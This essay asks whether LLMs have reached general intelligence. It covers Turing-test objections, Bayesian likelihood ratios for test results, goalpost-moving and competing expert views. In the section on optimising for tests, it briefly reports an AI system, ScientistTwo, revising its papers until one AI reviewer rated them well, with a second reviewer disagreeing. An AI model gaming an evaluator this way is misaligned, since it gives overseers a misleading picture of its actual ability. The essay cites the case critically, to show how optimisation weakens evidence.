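In 1990 the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that Turing's test is too strict. He imagined an island whose inhabitants know only one flying animal, the seagull. They decide that a machine can fly if nobody watching on radar can tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes, helicopters and bats all fail, because the inhabitants are testing for flying like a seagull. French thought Turing's test was likewise a test for thinking like a human.

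French suggested questions that would expose any machine that hadn't lived a human life. A judge could ask how good "Flugblogs" would be as a name for a breakfast cereal, or how good a hiding place a pile of dry leaves would make. People tend to agree on the answers without being able to say why, because they draw on years of having a body and belonging to a culture. He concluded that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass.

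LLMs have complicated this conclusion. They have never had a childhood or hidden in dry leaves, but some, when given a persona prompt, have passed for human with students and online workers. They have learned many of the associations French had in mind from what people have written about their lives. Better judges might still catch them with his questions, as the judges who were rock climbers caught a model that couldn't talk convincingly about fear.

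His argument that passing isn't necessary for intelligence holds either way, since an intelligent machine with a different history might fail because it had never been cold or embarrassed. The argument also suggests that a pass may not show much, because a machine could imitate human associations very well and still be unable to plan a week's work.

The objection applies only to tests of resemblance to humans. A system doesn't need to have tasted cereal to remember that someone corrected what they said about an allergy three weeks ago, so talking sensibly over weeks is a fairer requirement than passing for human. Even that may not be necessary for general intelligence. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares LLMs that can't recall earlier conversations to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. They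 would still give an employer reason to hesitate before assigning either a month-long project.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

Since neither test is strictly necessary or sufficient, it is more useful to ask how far a result should shift someone's opinion. Bayes' theorem gives the answer in terms of odds:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a pass is the chance that a general system passes divided by the chance that a narrow one does. If general systems pass a test 90% of the time and narrow ones 50%, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that a system was general (odds of 1 to 4) should raise the odds to 1.8 to 4, or about 31%, after it passes. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

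A failure on the same test has a ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which would lower the same person's estimate from 20% to about 5%. This test is therefore much better at ruling general intelligence out than at establishing it. In the extreme cases, passing is necessary if general systems always pass, so a failure brings the odds to zero, and it is sufficient if narrow systems never pass, so a pass makes general intelligence certain.

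Once a test becomes famous, developers have a reason to train for it, and this changes the ratio:

| Situation | General systems pass | Narrow systems pass | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original test | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| The same test, after developers train for it | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 0.5 |
| A harder test that nobody has trained for | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |

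Almost every system passes the test in the second row, so a pass is almost no evidence of general intelligence. The third test is unfair to general systems, which fail it 40% of the time, but a pass is much stronger evidence because narrow systems almost never pass.

Optimisation doesn't require retraining the model. In the Turing tests, people chose a persona prompt after trying several. ScientistTwo revised its papers until one AI reviewer rated them well, but a second AI reviewer rated the changes much less favourably. Submitting many papers has a similar effect. Suppose each paper from a general system has a 50% chance of acceptance and each paper from a narrow one has a 10% chance. If a system submits one paper and it is accepted, the odds that the system is general are multiplied by 5. If all we know is that at least one of 20 papers got in, the multiplier falls to about 1.1, because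 the narrow system would manage that 88% of the time. The complete record would be far more informative. Ten acceptances out of 20 would multiply the odds by about 27,000, if the decisions were independent.

Training for a test does less to weaken it as a marker of general intelligence when the only practical way to do better is to become more general. This is the best argument for long conversations with hostile experts, who can invent their questions after the developers have finished the system. The argument is weaker for papers, because a system can become very good at writing standard machine learning papers without learning to do much else.

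The ratio also depends on who is taking the test. Maudlin compares judging intelligence to judging fruit. A quick look in a grocery store is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it wouldn't be if we learned that many people had spent years making imitation apples. In his view, it isn't prejudice to accept a conversation as proof of intelligence in a person but not in a computer trained on human conversation, because the computer has another way of producing the same words.

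This is a good reason to give an LLM's pass less weight than a person's. Maudlin goes further. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him that such a system was intelligent, he said no. The fruit analogy doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a careful enough examination can distinguish an apple from an imitation.

### Moving the goalposts

People who think AI has met the old standards often accuse critics of moving the goalposts. For decades, conversation was the standard example of something only a mind could do. When LLMs began to pass for human with ordinary judges, many people decided that the Turing test had never measured intelligence and asked for something harder. If every success leads to a new demand, no result can prove the critics wrong. Johnson reports a related complaint from Chen and his co-authors, that industry leaders want perfect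 reliability or revolutionary discoveries from AI, although nobody expects either from an individual person before calling that person intelligent.

The critics reply that the pass exposed a flaw in the test. People chose conversation because they assumed that a narrow system would almost never succeed at it. Then systems that passed for human turned out to have weaknesses that a generally intelligent person wouldn't have, so it was reasonable to raise the estimate of how often narrow systems pass. That makes every pass, including earlier ones, weaker evidence of general intelligence.

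This reply can be circular, because someone who is sure in advance that LLMs are narrow will take every success as a sign that the test is flawed. A critic therefore needs independent evidence of narrowness. Some comes from LLMs of about the same generation as those that passed, which did much worse on ordinary tasks when a user revealed the details one message at a time.

An objection to a test is also more credible if it was made before machines succeeded at the test. Eliza was fooling people in 1966, and Block and French published their arguments decades before any LLM. Someone who rejected the Turing test for those reasons in 1995 can consistently reject it now. The charge of inconsistency is fairer against someone who treated conversation as decisive until machines could do it.

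Chen and his co-authors also shift their own standard. Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, points out that they begin by defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that need a body, Chen and his co-authors call the requirement an anthropocentric bias, although their own definition refers to humans. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the same article, objects that the article moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as though they were the same.

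TMLR is openly raising its standard for acceptance as AI improves. The journal has always expected submissions to go beyond a typical class project, and it now intends to count as a class project any research that someone can do by putting a few generic prompts into an agentic system. This makes sense for a journal, which wants to publish things its readers couldn't easily get for themselves. But it makes acceptance useless as a fixed measure of progress in AI, because papers will stop being acceptable once a system can produce them from generic prompts.

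The best protection against this is to write the standard down before anyone knows the result. Marcus did so in 2022 with his five tasks, and the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet have been public since 2002. Neither standard is a perfect measure of general intelligence, but nobody can quietly change it after a machine succeeds.

### The case that AGI is here

In an October 2023 essay in Noema, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made an early case that the new AI models had general intelligence. Older systems did the one task their developers built them for. The new models could discuss almost any subject, in many languages, and do tasks nobody had specifically trained them for if a user described the task in ordinary words. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought this generality was the important step, and that the models' many faults were a matter of quality. They compared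 the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable by later standards but is now famous as the first general-purpose electronic computer.

Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the philosopher David Danks updated the argument in Nature in early 2026. Their main principle is that machines and people should be judged by the same standard. We judge other people to be intelligent from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without a single decisive test. According to Daily Nous' summary, they say we do this on much weaker evidence than LLMs have already provided.

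According to Johnson, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it. They judge that the best LLMs have reached the first two. If Claude's proof that VP and VNP differ holds up, the third tier now has at least one candidate.

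Several weak tests could together provide persuasive evidence. Five independent passes, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would multiply the odds by about 19, raising someone's confidence that a system has general intelligence from 20% to 83%. But an LLM's performance on all of these tests comes from training on much the same body of text, so one underlying skill could account for several passes. The five results may then be little stronger as evidence than one or two.

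Chen and his co-authors also answer a series of objections:

- LLMs make things up, but people also have false memories and state them with confidence.
- LLMs need far more data than a child, but a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equally strong player who took one.
- LLMs have no bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.
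- LLMs don't set their own goals, but an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never spoke first.

The chess answer is good only if intelligence means what a system can do now, rather than how well it can learn. The last answer persuaded fewer readers. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thinks general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals when the situation changes and adapting behaviour to pursue them. The oracle example rests on the opposite assumption, with no argument for it. On the first objection, another commenter points out that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky, and expects an LLM's errors to be much harder to predict.

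The strongest argument for the two tests is that people and AI systems should be judged by the same standard. If a system knows more, writes better and solves harder problems than an ordinary adult, anyone who calls the adult generally intelligent but not the system has to name something the adult can do that the system can't.

### The case that it isn't

Marcus, the computer scientist François Chollet and LeCun each have a candidate for the missing thing.

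Marcus's standard for general intelligence is a complete set of abilities, as the definition he helped to write requires. GPT-5's clearest gap is long-term memory storage, where it scored zero. Even many spectacular successes at mathematics don't make up for this, because an ordinary adult can learn a colleague's preferences and still know them months later. The strength of this argument depends on whether external memory counts.

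Chollet equates intelligence with efficient learning. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much experience the system needed to acquire it, because a developer can raise skill by adding training data. By this reasoning, papers and conversation are both poor tests for LLMs, which were trained on huge numbers of both. This objection is better than the complaint that LLMs only predict text, because it leads to an experiment. ARC-AGI-3, from the organisation Chollet co-founded, is such an experiment, and in one set-up GPT-6 Astra was more efficient than the typical human.

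That result removes much of the easiest evidence for Chollet's view. ARC Prize was already cautious about high scores before the result, so it didn't change its standard when it refused to call Astra an AGI. But people who hold Chollet's view now need another task on which humans clearly learn faster than AI.

LeCun's candidate is an understanding of the physical world. In 2022, he and Browning argued against systems trained on language alone, claiming that language carries only a small part of what people know. A person who has carried a full cup upstairs knows things about liquids and balance that few writers have described. The claim is hard to test with papers or conversation, because both consist of language. It also applies less directly to current models than to those of 2022, because developers now train many of them on images and sound. A robot that could work in an unfamiliar kitchen,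 which is one of the tasks on Marcus's list, would be much better evidence against LeCun than another published paper.
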